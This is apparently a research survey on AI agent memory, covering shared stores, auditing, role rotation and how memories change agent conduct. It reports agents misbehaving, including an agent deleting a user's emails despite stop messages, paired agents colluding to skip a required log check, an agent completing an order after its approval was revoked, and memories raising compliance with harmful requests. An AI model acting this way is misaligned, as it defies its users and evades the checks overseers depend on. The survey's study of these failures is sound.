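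An incident in February 2026 shows how an agent can lose a restriction but continue its task. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that an agent built with OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the system condensed the agent's context to save space. According to Yue's account, which Willison reproduces, this removed her original instruction. The agent kept deleting emails while Yue sent it messages to stop. An expiry rule that removes text regardless of its importance could have the same effect, though no such rule was involved here.

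Supporters can reply that safety rules should be exempt from expiry. The company could keep them as core facts in SSGM or in a read-only store attached to every instance. But someone has to choose the protected rules, and will mostly choose those that people thought of in advance. The lesson about the chemical came from experience, so a person would have to find it in the sales instance's notes and add it to the protected rules. The system must also load the rule into the instance's context whenever it applies, since a stored rule can still be missing from the context.

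Lam and colleagues warn that a system which rejects whatever conflicts with its established memory may never accept a customer's new address. They regard distinguishing drift from a legitimate update as an unsolved problem.

### Who does the auditing

Readable memory makes a company safer only if someone reads it. If 500 instances each filled a store of 2,000 documents, there would be a million to read. People can read a sample, and AI auditors will have to read the rest.

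The instance itself, or another one attached to the same store, could audit the notes with the least effort because it already has the context, but the bad notes may have biased it. Mallen's monitor avoids that bias because it works without the memories.

An auditor is less accurate when it can't see the history of the current task. When Pan and colleagues gave their predictor only the memories and the task description, the chance that it ranked a random harmful memory above a random harmless one fell from 94 percent to 87 percent in one collection, from 94 to 86 in another, and from 83 to 78 in the hardest. A company can supply that history without connecting the auditor to the memory store. It can give a fresh instance the note in question, the record of the task and the official approval rule, and ask whether they are consistent.

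A fresh instance auditing the memory of another instance of the same model still shares whatever errors came from training. A different model would probably share fewer of them. Checking notes against outside evidence, such as GitHub's citations, depends less on the auditor's outlook. A note about priorities often has no such evidence to check against, so a person has to decide whether the instance should keep it.

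## The case for one shared memory

If forty sales instances each note that the director sends approval forms late, a reviewer may have to find forty differently worded notes and make the same decision about each. People who favour a canonical memory would have all forty instances write to one store. The reviewer could then decide once, and every instance would read the decision.

Sharing also keeps lessons that the other safeguards tend to lose. With a 28-day disuse rule, the sales instance had only a 7 percent chance of needing its note about chemical shipments again before the note expired. If forty instances share the note and each gets one such order a year, the chance that at least one of them uses it within 28 days is $1 - e^{-40 \times 28/365}$, or about 95 percent. The other thirty-nine can also learn from the note without making the same mistake themselves.

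Sharing one memory removes a source of divergence between instances with the same weights, leaving only their tasks, their instructions and chance. It also gives an auditor one store to read instead of hundreds.

### Copies that report to a central mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the most ambitious version of this idea in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AGIs. "Mega-Sundar", an AI counterpart of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sits at its centre and keeps creating specialized copies of itself and reabsorbing what they learn. Mega-Sundar could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, whereas a human chief executive sees filtered reports and people need years to teach one another what they know.

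Patel expects such a firm to have no principal-agent problem, in which workers pursue interests other than the firm's. That follows only if the copies stay loyal to the central plan, or if reabsorbing them corrects the ones that don't. He compares the arrangement to a large model checking a smaller model's drafts, but he doesn't explain how the centre would choose between two copies that return with opposite lessons. He was 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work.

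The essay also shows that pooling knowledge does not necessarily make it easier to inspect. Mega-Sundar might absorb lessons through written summaries, but also through the models' internal representations or direct edits to its weights, which outsiders could not read. Patel expects the shareholders to know "roughly nothing" about a firm whose AI workers know everything. The shared memories that companies can use in 2026 are mostly text, so the argument that shared memory is easier to inspect applies better to them than to mega-Sundar.

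### How a note becomes shared memory

An instance begins by writing a note, and the system attaches a label to it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define a write as

$$w_i = (a_i, c_i, s_i, t_i, p_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the author, $c_i$ the content, $s_i$ the scope (who may read it), $t_i$ its place in time and $p_i$ its provenance, or where the information came from. A note might record that sales instance 12 wrote "refunds within 30 days of delivery" on Tuesday, for all instances that deal with customers, after reading finance's policy page.

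The system then has to decide what to do with the note. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) lists the options as adding it, updating or merging an existing entry, superseding one, quarantining the new note, or rejecting it. It also recommends keeping notes private by default and publishing them deliberately. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which only one manager agent can change the memory.

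A shared memory system must recognize that two notes are about the same thing before it can resolve a contradiction between them. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for software projects by turning each note into fields for the item it concerns, the property it describes, the circumstances in which it applies, and a value. Two notes conflict if everything matches except the value. The system marks one as current and keeps the other, labelled as contested or superseded, so that a person can later see what it rejected.

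Other instances can now read the result, but an instance may also find an old private note that contradicts it. The system in *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) ranks a team's memory above an individual's, then a valid memory above an outdated one, then a newer one above an older one. The first rule makes the team's store canonical.

### Two refund rules

On Monday, finance shortens the refund period from 60 days to 30 and updates its policy page. On Tuesday, one sales instance reads the page and records the 30-day rule. On Wednesday, another instance uses an old email template to answer a customer and records the old 60-day rule. On Thursday, a customer asks to return something delivered 45 days ago.

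If the last write wins, Wednesday's note replaces Tuesday's and the customer gets a refund that the company no longer offers. So does every similar customer after that, because a wrong entry reaches all the instances as quickly as a right one. This rule takes little effort to apply, and it works well for a customer's delivery address, where the newest information is usually correct. It fails here because it uses the date an instance wrote the note instead of the date of the note's source.

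A language model could instead merge the two notes. It might produce "30 to 60 days", which was never anyone's policy, or "usually 30 days, sometimes 60", which leaves each instance to choose, so the instances could diverge again. But merging is the best method when both notes are partly right. If business customers' contracts still gave them 60 days, a merged note could list both rules and which customers each applies to.

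A person in finance would almost certainly get it right, but not immediately. If the instances handle 40 refund requests a day and finance takes two days to reply, 80 requests arrive in the meantime. The company could hold back only those made between 31 and 60 days after delivery, since both rules give the same result for all the others. Volume is a larger problem than delay, because if each of 500 instances caused one conflict a week, people would have to settle 100 every working day. It makes more sense to send them only the conflicts that involve money, permissions or priorities.

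Rules about evidence can settle many of the remaining disagreements. For software records, Zhou and colleagues compare the strength of the evidence for each claim, then its recency, and ask a language model only if both are tied. That method favors the policy page over the template, so the 30-day rule stands. They tested a general version of the system on 75 questions on which sources disagreed, with the sources' names hidden. It answered 97 percent correctly, compared with 61 percent for a majority vote among agents and 32 percent for merging their answers.

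The system did less well on records from real software projects, scoring 51 percent against 61 percent for a plain one-pass summary. In a related experiment, small models trained for the purpose made no errors when comparing two claims but scored only 30 percent at extracting the claims from raw notes. A company that writes its refund rules as structured entries would avoid much of that difficulty. Evidence also cannot show whether the instances should copy the director's late approval forms.

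### Memory and dreaming in Managed Agents

Anthropic released memory for Managed Agents in April 2026. A session can use up to eight memory stores, each either read-only or writable. A company could give every instance a read-only store of company rules, a store its team can edit, and a private one. When an instance changes a shared store, the service passes the change to the other sessions that use it. According to Anthropic, stores are writable by default, so a company that wants to protect its rules has to set their store to read-only.

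The service can also keep simultaneous edits from erasing each other. A program that updates a memory can send a fingerprint of the text it originally read, and the service refuses the update if the text has changed since. This check doesn't detect a conflict between two separate files that contain opposite refund rules. The agents, a developer or the dreaming process has to find it.

Dreaming, the consolidation feature Anthropic introduced in May 2026, writes a new store and leaves the old one intact. Each run covers one store and 1 to 100 past sessions, and takes minutes to a few hours. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds lessons drawn from several sessions. A developer can specify what to focus on or leave unchanged, and can watch the run in progress.

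When dreaming finishes, a person can review the new memory store in Anthropic's console, then attach it to future sessions or delete it. Anthropic says a company can also let dreaming update memory automatically, without this review. Some customers report large performance gains. The feature was still a research preview in November 2026.

Choosing "the latest value" would favour Wednesday's 60-day note over Tuesday's correct one. The model that does the dreaming also reads the transcripts, so it might trace the 60-day rule to an old template, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't guarantee that it will. A developer could lower the risk by instructing it to preserve finance's rules unchanged. Running sessions also can't switch stores, so when a company adopts a new one, it has two canonical memories for a while.

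### Testing a shared memory service

Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial shared memory service, by creating teams of agents and checking what each agent could write, find and trace.

| Test | Correct result | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: searching for another team's notes | Notes stay hidden | 92 of 164 |
| Scope: opening another team's note directly, after a repair | Access refused | 36 of 36 |
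| Contradiction: all attempts | Service detects the conflict | 98 of 200 |
| Contradiction: both notes stored | Older note marked as outdated | 90 of 90 |
| Provenance: following four linked notes to their origin | Every note and author correct | 50 of 50 |
| Propagation: agents on the writer's team | New note found | 117 of 120 |
| Propagation: agents on other teams | New note stays hidden | 80 of 80 |

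The repair in the second row was needed because MemClaw correctly identified an agent with limited permissions but did not apply those permissions when the agent requested another team's note by its identifier. The company fixed this a day after the test. A shared store makes such mistakes more serious, because a permission check may be the only thing separating the payroll notes from the sales notes.

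The system detected few contradictions because it filtered out near-duplicates first. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 test notes, many before the slower check for contradictions could compare them. "Refunds within 30 days" and "refunds within 60 days" differ by one digit, so such a filter could discard the correction as a copy of the old rule. The researchers propose checking for contradictions first. They acknowledge that their test notes were unusually repetitive, which probably caused some of the rejections.

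The same group built the service and the tests, and it did not compare the service with others. Still, it published its failures prominently, and the provenance results support the claim that people can trace a shared note to whoever wrote it.

### Acting on a rule that has just changed

In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue that the most pressing open problem in the field is keeping many agents' views of a changing memory consistent. They say a system needs both rules for when and in what order one agent's changes become visible to the others, and a way to reconcile conflicting versions when an agent reads them. Computer engineers solved similar problems for processors that share memory, but agents also have to work out whether two sentences contradict each other. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues knew of no formal definition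 of consistency for agents.

Three months later, Khan (2026) supplied definitions and computer-checked proofs for part of the problem in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. Khan divides an agent's work into reading from memory, generating a response, and writing the result. Generation can take seconds or minutes, during which the memory may change. A sales instance could read the 60-day rule, spend half a minute composing a promise to the customer, and send it just after finance has changed the rule. The promise would then be wrong even though every entry in the shared store was correct.

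In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, this kind of error occurred in 1, 35 or 100 percent of cases, depending on the type of work. Khan designed the easiest and hardest types to be extreme, so these figures don't show how common the error is in practice. One remedy is to check, just before the agent acts, whether anything it read has changed. This increased the amount of text processed by about 8 percent in one type of work and didn't clearly increase it in the others. Locking the memory while an agent works also prevents the error, but the models then processed up to 1.6 times as much text with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but deployed models generally don't.

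### One record, different readings

Even when all instances have the current version of a shared record, they may interpret it differently. Supporters of shared memory generally accept this, and it matters most when the instances run on different models. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, gave 176 invented memories to three models from different families and compared the facts in their answers. Agreement averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the memories to remove ambiguity raised it to about 0.74, a difference well within chance variation. But the study didn't measure how often one model agrees with itself, so some of the disagreement might remain among identical copies.

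Other studies tested whether one model's memories help another model. *MemCollab* (2026) found that handing them over directly can lower performance, because the notes mix knowledge of the task with the first model's habits. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), another model's memories helped, though less than a model's own. In *MemRL* (2026), a memory built by Gemini 3 Pro improved the scores of three other models on a difficult exam. Useful advice evidently transfers between models fairly often, but two models can benefit from the same note while interpreting it differently. Copies of one model avoid most of this problem until the company upgrades the model and leaves the old notes in place.

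Role instructions can make even identical copies diverge. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) gave three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) a stored memory and a written work procedure that contradicted each other. Some conflicts concerned permission, as when the memory forbade changing a database without approval and the procedure required it. One model followed the procedure in 97 percent of these runs and another in 28 percent.

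The order of the texts also affected what a single model did. When the memory and the procedure disagreed about the steps of a task, the smallest model followed the procedure 76 percent of the time if the procedure was closer to the request, but 48 percent if the memory was closer. Two instances of that model could therefore read the same shared note and act differently because their prompts put it in different places. In 89 percent of all runs the model didn't mention the conflict, so a manager would rarely learn of it. Pandey didn't test any leading commercial models, which may be more consistent.

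A company can tell its instances which source takes precedence. When Pandey added an instruction to put the procedure first, the model that had followed the procedure in 28 percent of the permission conflicts followed it in 90 percent. A company with a canonical memory would want the opposite instruction, which Pandey didn't test. It would also have to put that instruction into every role's prompt, and the roles would still need different prompts. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature* (2026) reported that in Managed Agents, specialists working under a lead agent share files, but each has its own context, instructions and tools. The sales and audit instances could both read that approval comes before the offer, but only the sales instance would have instructions to close the deal by this evening.

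A correct shared record may not show whether an agent acted on it, which also weakens the argument that people need only one place to inspect. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that completes an order after learning that its approval has been revoked. The shared record correctly shows the revocation whether or not the agent obeys it. The paper also examines 398 pairs of runs in which one run met its obligations and the other didn't. Removing one kind of evidence, such as whether the agent had received a message or whether a repair had lasted, made the two runs' records identical in 328 pairs.

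An auditor therefore needs logs of what each instance read and did, as well as the shared memory. Managed Agents records when an instance opens a memory file, which shows that the instance received the rule but not whether it relied on the rule. To test that, the auditor would have to rerun the decision with the memory altered, as Pan and colleagues do.

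## Rotating instances across roles, or letting them specialize

Even if the sales and audit instances shared every memory, the sales instance would still have customers waiting and a director who sends the forms late. Working in a role changes an instance, so supporters of rotation want to limit how long it stays in one role. Supporters of specialization accept that roles make instances different, because a specialist can be better at its own job and can catch mistakes that others miss.

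### What rotation should prevent

An instance that works only for the sales department may start to treat the department's success as its own aim. It may also reach a quiet arrangement with another instance it regularly works with. For example, if the same audit instance reviews its forms every week, the audit instance may start to overlook late forms in return for prompt answers to its questions. And a shortcut used only in that department can last for years if nobody from outside ever does the job.

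Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, explain that regulatory agencies rotate staff because officials who deal with one industry for a long time can adopt its outlook without noticing. They suggest similarly moving AI agents between pools of tasks, changing their partners and model versions, and rotating the agents that oversee them. They did not test these measures, so the evidence on whether rotation works comes mostly from people.

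### Bribery games and audits

Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, ran a laboratory experiment in Bonn after the German government decided to rotate officials in sensitive posts. (The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, appeared in 2004.) In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to a player acting as an official. Making an offer cost the firm a fee of 2 talers, and an official who accepted received three times the amount offered. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other players. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

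If the firm pays 6 talers and the official makes the corrupt decision, both end the round with 48. But the official could take the bribe, decide honestly and end with 54. A purely selfish official therefore makes the corrupt decision only in the hope of more bribes from the same firm, and rotation removes that hope.

Abbink gave 54 players a new random partner every round and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment. Firms offered an average of 1.65 talers with rotation and 2.93 without it. Officials made the corrupt decision in 14.3 percent of rounds with rotation and 43.3 percent without it. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favor under rotation.

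Later experiments found mostly similar effects of rotation on officials but different effects on firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when they dealt with strangers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions.

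A newcomer in these games has nothing to learn about the job, so the data don't measure the drawbacks of rotation, as Abbink points out. Company audits give a better idea of them. Since 2002, American law has required the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over at least every five years. Congress also considered making companies change audit firms. A 2003 government study, quoted in Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation*, concluded that this might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the cost of changing and the new auditor's lack of knowledge about the client.

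The results since then are mixed. *Mandatory Audit Rotation*, an international study, found that companies manipulated their earnings less and reported losses sooner after countries adopted rotation rules. But audits were worse in the year before and the year after a company changed auditors. In the United States, there is little evidence that bringing in a new audit partner improves the audit.

### What the newcomer has to rediscover

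Coding agents also lose time when they take over another agent's work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had another agent finish the task each time. When both agents ran on the same model, the successor needed a median of 99 steps with only the code, 53 with a written summary, and 41 with its predecessor's full log. The records had a smaller effect on success, with the successor solving 46 percent of tasks without them and 51 to 53 percent with them.

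Summaries can lose more information when each holder of a role builds on the last holder's summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small games that had hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played once each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent had done after playing four times.

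Liu then gave each new agent the complete record of earlier games, and the loss disappeared, so changing the agent had not caused the loss by itself. In another version, the new agent still received only 300 characters, but whoever wrote them could read the complete record. This recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where it was largest. A company that rotates its instances should therefore keep the full record of each role and write every handover note from that record, instead of revising the previous note.

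### Moving an instance or replacing it

An employee who changes departments keeps their memories but leaves their files behind. With AI instances, an organization can choose either to move an instance together with its memory store and give it new instructions, or to put a fresh instance into the role and attach the notes that earlier instances left there.

An instance that keeps its memory can take its habits to a new role. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check each other's reports on computer code. The rule allowed an agent to accept a report only after reading its partner's complete log, but the channel between them was too narrow to carry it. Accepting usually earned a reward, and many pairs began to accept reports based on short summaries. Cahyono saved 45 such histories, 15 from each of three models, and replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh instance.

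When the reward stopped at the same moment, the fresh instance never broke the rule. Its experienced partner still broke it in 73, 99 or 56 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. In two of the models, the experienced agent broke the rule less often than it had with its old partner (down from 88 to 73 percent and from 100 to 56), so a fresh instance that follows the rules can have some influence. But if the company moved the experienced agent to another department, the agent would probably take much of the habit with it.

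When the reward continued, the newcomers learned the shortcut too, so rotation can't do much about a shortcut that the job keeps rewarding. With one model, pairs that included an experienced agent were breaking the rule together again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. With another, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. With the third, pairs took up the shortcut within five rounds in every run, even when both agents were fresh.

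New instructions also may not fully override the memory an instance carries into a role. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran a simulated society of agents, each with a fixed description of its character and a memory it wrote itself. They gave the memory of one strongly authoritarian agent to twenty ordinary agents, who kept their own descriptions. On a set of personality tests, the twenty moved about 60 percent of the way toward the authoritarian agent. Giving them its description instead, while they kept their own memories, moved them slightly less. A role's instructions are the same general kind of description, so the result may apply to role rotation, although the authoritarian agent was an extreme character and the tests measured personality rather than work in a role such as audit.

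Starting a fresh instance avoids this, but the new instance can pick up the old habits from the role's notes. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through long shopping, travel planning and web search tasks, and let the new model read the old one's history. In the shopping tasks, the larger of two models normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one. After reading the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. These habits came from a different model rather than a different job, but a fresh sales instance that reads a year of offers sent before approval also has past behavior to copy.

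Summarizing the history reduced the copying of both good and bad habits. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, it completed 29 percent of the remaining tasks with the full history and 15 percent with a summary. So the complete record that preserves knowledge in Liu's games can also pass on bad habits. Liu's version with an informed note writer looks like the best compromise, though the company has to trust whoever writes the note, because the newcomer gets most of the knowledge without reading hundreds of examples of how its predecessor worked.

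### What rotation does to divergence

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have rotated roles among language-model agents and measured whether they diverged less. Cahyono's comes closest, but it measured whether pairs broke a rule. Other systems change roles for different reasons. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes agents that switch roles to suit the task. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that names a new leader each round so that it can keep working when some agents fail or cheat. Few existing tests would suit an experiment on role rotation. According to *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), tests of role-playing mainly check whether an agent stays in character, and few follow an organization's decisions over time.

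Suppose that instances keep their memories when they change roles. To use invented numbers, each day of sales work moves an instance 3 points away from the tested state, and each day of audit work moves it 1 point in the same direction. After 60 days in fixed roles, the sales instance is at 180 and the audit instance is at 60. If they swap roles every 10 days, they are never more than 20 points apart, and both are at 120 after 60 days. Rotation limits the divergence between the instances but doesn't reduce their average shift from the tested state, which is 120 in both cases.

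Even that overstates how much rotation reduces divergence. Rotation does nothing about random changes, which build up in an instance whatever its role. Experiences also don't always average out, since an instance that saved a note about a shortcut it learned in sales may still have that note after ten days in audit. Using fresh instances would also reduce the group shift, to the extent that the notes they are given in each role are sound.

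### The case for specialists

Robin Hanson's reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias gives reasons to let copies differ. Shulman wanted to do all the work with short-lived copies of one carefully tested emulation. Hanson objects that copies adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind with all their adaptations. The organization would then have to pick one copy for everything, and the best all-rounder may be worse at each task than that task's specialist. Suppose one copy scores 90 at sales and 40 at auditing, another scores 40 and 90, and a third scores 70 at both. The third has the best average, but a company that used it for both jobs would score 20 points lower in each than if it used the specialists.

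Hanson also expects the copies' values to change as they adapt to local conditions, and thinks that finding and removing those differences could be expensive. Human teams often share values much more closely than nations do. Hanson accepts that copies with the same intensive training will find it easier to cooperate, but sees no reason for this to extend far beyond the group that does similar work.

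The point about merging is weaker for agents that keep their memories as text. A company can put the sales instance's delivery addresses and the audit instance's search methods in one folder, and a single instance can open whichever file it needs. The specialization is mostly in the notes, so a fresh instance with the right notes can do a specialist's job. Notes about priorities are harder to merge, because "close the deal today" and "wait for the form" can't both come first. Merging is also harder if the instances have learned through changes to their weights.

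### Contracts and their enforcers

If specialists don't share values, they need another basis for cooperation. Hanson proposes property rights, contracts and trade, which already allow people with different aims to work together. An emulation could agree to its terms before anyone creates it, including what resources it starts with and that its life will end when it can no longer cover its expenses. Copies of different people would need such rules anyway to protect them from one another, so applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

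In the company, sales and finance could turn the existing approval rule into a fixed agreement, and the email system could block any offer above the limit that finance hasn't approved. The sales instance would then be unable to break the rule, even if it thought the rule was foolish.

An email system can check that an approval exists, but someone still has to judge whether finance had good reasons to give it. An AI instance in that role can drift too. The agents in Cahyono's experiment were supposed to enforce a written rule on one another, but they stopped applying it even though its wording never changed. Penalties didn't reliably get them to follow it again. When Cahyono took away 10 points for each violation and explained why, one model's pairs went from breaking the rule together in 83 percent of rounds to 19 percent, but the other two models' pairs only dropped from 100 percent to 82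 and 86 percent.

Fixing the rule worked much better. Once Cahyono let complete logs through the channel, the agents read them and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, even though they still remembered their old habit. This suggests that the company should examine the two-day wait for approval before it examines the instances. If finance could answer within an hour, sales would have much less reason to send offers early, and audit would have fewer early offers to overlook.

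Enforcers are also the best candidates for rotation. They need to know less about each customer than sales instances do, and familiarity with the people they deal with does more harm in their role. In Cahyono's experiment, only a fresh instance given just the rule and the case reliably refused to go along, and only while nothing rewarded it for accepting. The company should therefore not judge its audit instances by how many offers they approve.

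### Votes among instances with different histories

Specialization may also make a group of instances more reliable by making their mistakes more independent. The majority vote that *AGI and Lock-in* proposed against random drift works only to the extent that the voters err independently. If five instances each have a 20 percent chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, the same as a single instance.

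Most real groups fall somewhere between. Suppose each instance estimates a number, such as the largest discount the company can afford, and its estimate is off by a shared lean $b$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If any two instances' random errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ estimates has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

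Adding instances shrinks only the last term. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the random part is 0.44 for five instances and about 0.31 for a hundred. Halving the correlation would reduce it to 0.32 for five instances, nearly as low as for the hundred. It is therefore better to look for voters with different histories before adding more voters with similar ones.

Adding voters does not reduce $b$. If every instance has come to think late forms are normal, and each therefore has a 60 percent chance of approving an improper offer, a majority of five will approve it 68 percent of the time, which is worse than a single instance.

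Giving copies different job titles may not make them different enough. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) left extra roles out of its panel of AI judges if their views would mostly agree, on the grounds that they add little diversity of judgment, and used a critic whose instructions encourage it to disagree. Idowu and colleagues recommend also mixing models from different developers, since copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same arrangement without discussing it. Mixing models should help with mistakes from training, but it doesn't fix a bad incentive. In Cahyono's experiment, when the newcomer ran on a different model and the reward continued, the pair went back to breaking the rule together within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

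Rotation also makes voting less useful. If every instance works in every department and keeps its memory, they all gain similar experience and their mistakes become more alike. For votes on large discounts, a company would do better to ask a long-serving sales instance, a long-serving audit instance and a fresh one. The sales instance knows the customer, the audit instance knows how such offers have gone wrong, and the fresh instance hasn't yet learned to treat late forms as normal.

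## How far memory changes conduct, and what a wipe undoes

All four safeguards are based on the assumption that an instance's memories affect what it does as well as what it knows. Researchers have tested this by keeping a model's weights fixed, changing its memories and giving it the same tasks, and have mostly found clear effects. There is much less evidence on whether copies with different memories diverge over time, or on how often a company would need to wipe their memories.

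### Harmless memories and worse decisions

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's private life and then set them unrelated professional tasks. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must choose between a quick and a comprehensive data check before a large merge of product catalogues. The benchmark, MEMDRIFT, contains 105 such scenarios from seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each set of memories illustrates one trait, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk.

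For each scenario, the researchers listed the tool settings that could do serious damage if the agent chose badly. They counted a setting as degraded if the agent chose a worse value with memories than without them. Across eight models, the biased memories degraded 38 to 83 percent of these settings. Memories of similar length and style that didn't show the trait degraded 5 to 12 percent.

These figures describe worst cases, because an AI system made four attempts at each scenario and the researchers kept the one with the largest effect. Some of the effect came from matching words, as when a memory mentions "quick" reading and a setting has the value "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that no such words matched, 85 percent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent in GPT-5.4. Memory software can add to the problem, because it often stores a general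 preference for speed and drops the detail that the preference was about novels.

MEMDRIFT's researchers wrote its memories for the purpose, but in one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), the agent wrote its own. A programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of ordinary software problems and noted the strategies that had worked. When the researchers then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4 percent of the requests without its notes and 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

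*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in seven models. The agents gathered memories only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. With memories, every model carried out more of these requests on all three sets of tests. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra general instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that web-browsing agents carried out.

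| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer prompts made little difference, so most of the change must come from the content of the memories. Zhao and colleagues think memories of completed tasks change conduct because they describe how to get things done and never when to refuse. Most of an instance's notes in the sales department would be of this kind.

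Part of the increase came from the agent becoming more competent. The researchers examined household tasks in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that better formatting was the main cause in 18 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the agent had previously failed because it wrote its commands in the wrong form, and it learned the right form from the memories.

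The agents' rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed high without intervention, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

A single event can also have a large effect. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every 10 rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

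### Reasoning and self-description

Memory may change an instance's priorities before its decisions visibly change. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 422 questions about topics such as careers, money and ethical dilemmas. They chose questions with no single right answer, and human raters confirmed that a good answer did not depend on who was asking. The models answered each question with and without a remembered fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability.

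Another model then sorted each step of the written reasoning into categories of values, such as preventing harm or respecting someone's feelings, so that the researchers could compare the sequence of priorities behind two answers. All ten kinds of personal fact changed the sequence in all four models. On one of the two measures, the average shift was between 0.35 and 0.98 standard deviations above a model's ordinary variation. Meaningless additions, such as filler words or blank space, produced no clear shift in the two models tested with them.

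The answers often remained plausible, although human raters found them less helpful. Fang and colleagues therefore treat the shifts as a warning sign and not as direct evidence of harm. The result gives an auditor reason to read an instance's reasoning as well as its decisions, because the sales and audit instances might give the same answer today for different reasons and disagree on a harder case later.

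Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, let agents rewrite descriptions of their own character. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed original profile and an editable copy, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. After recording enough important memories, the agent compared the two profiles and decided whether to revise the copy.

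Over nine runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." But revisions were rare. In a separate set of shorter runs, 5 of 25 agents changed their profiles when they needed few memories before reflecting, and only 1 did when they needed many.

Ng and colleagues did not show that agents with new boundaries behaved differently. Asking an agent to compare two versions of itself may also have suggested that it should have changed, and the experiment had no control group without assigned characters. If the changes were real, many people would welcome some of them, and a wipe would have removed those along with any bad ones.

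### Copies with separate histories

Most of these experiments compare a model that has memories with the same model without them, so they are better evidence of group shift than of divergence. If every copy mainly records how to complete tasks, all of them may become more likely to carry out harmful requests while still behaving alike. To measure divergence, researchers have to start several identical copies, let each gather its own memories, and see how much their behavior comes to differ.

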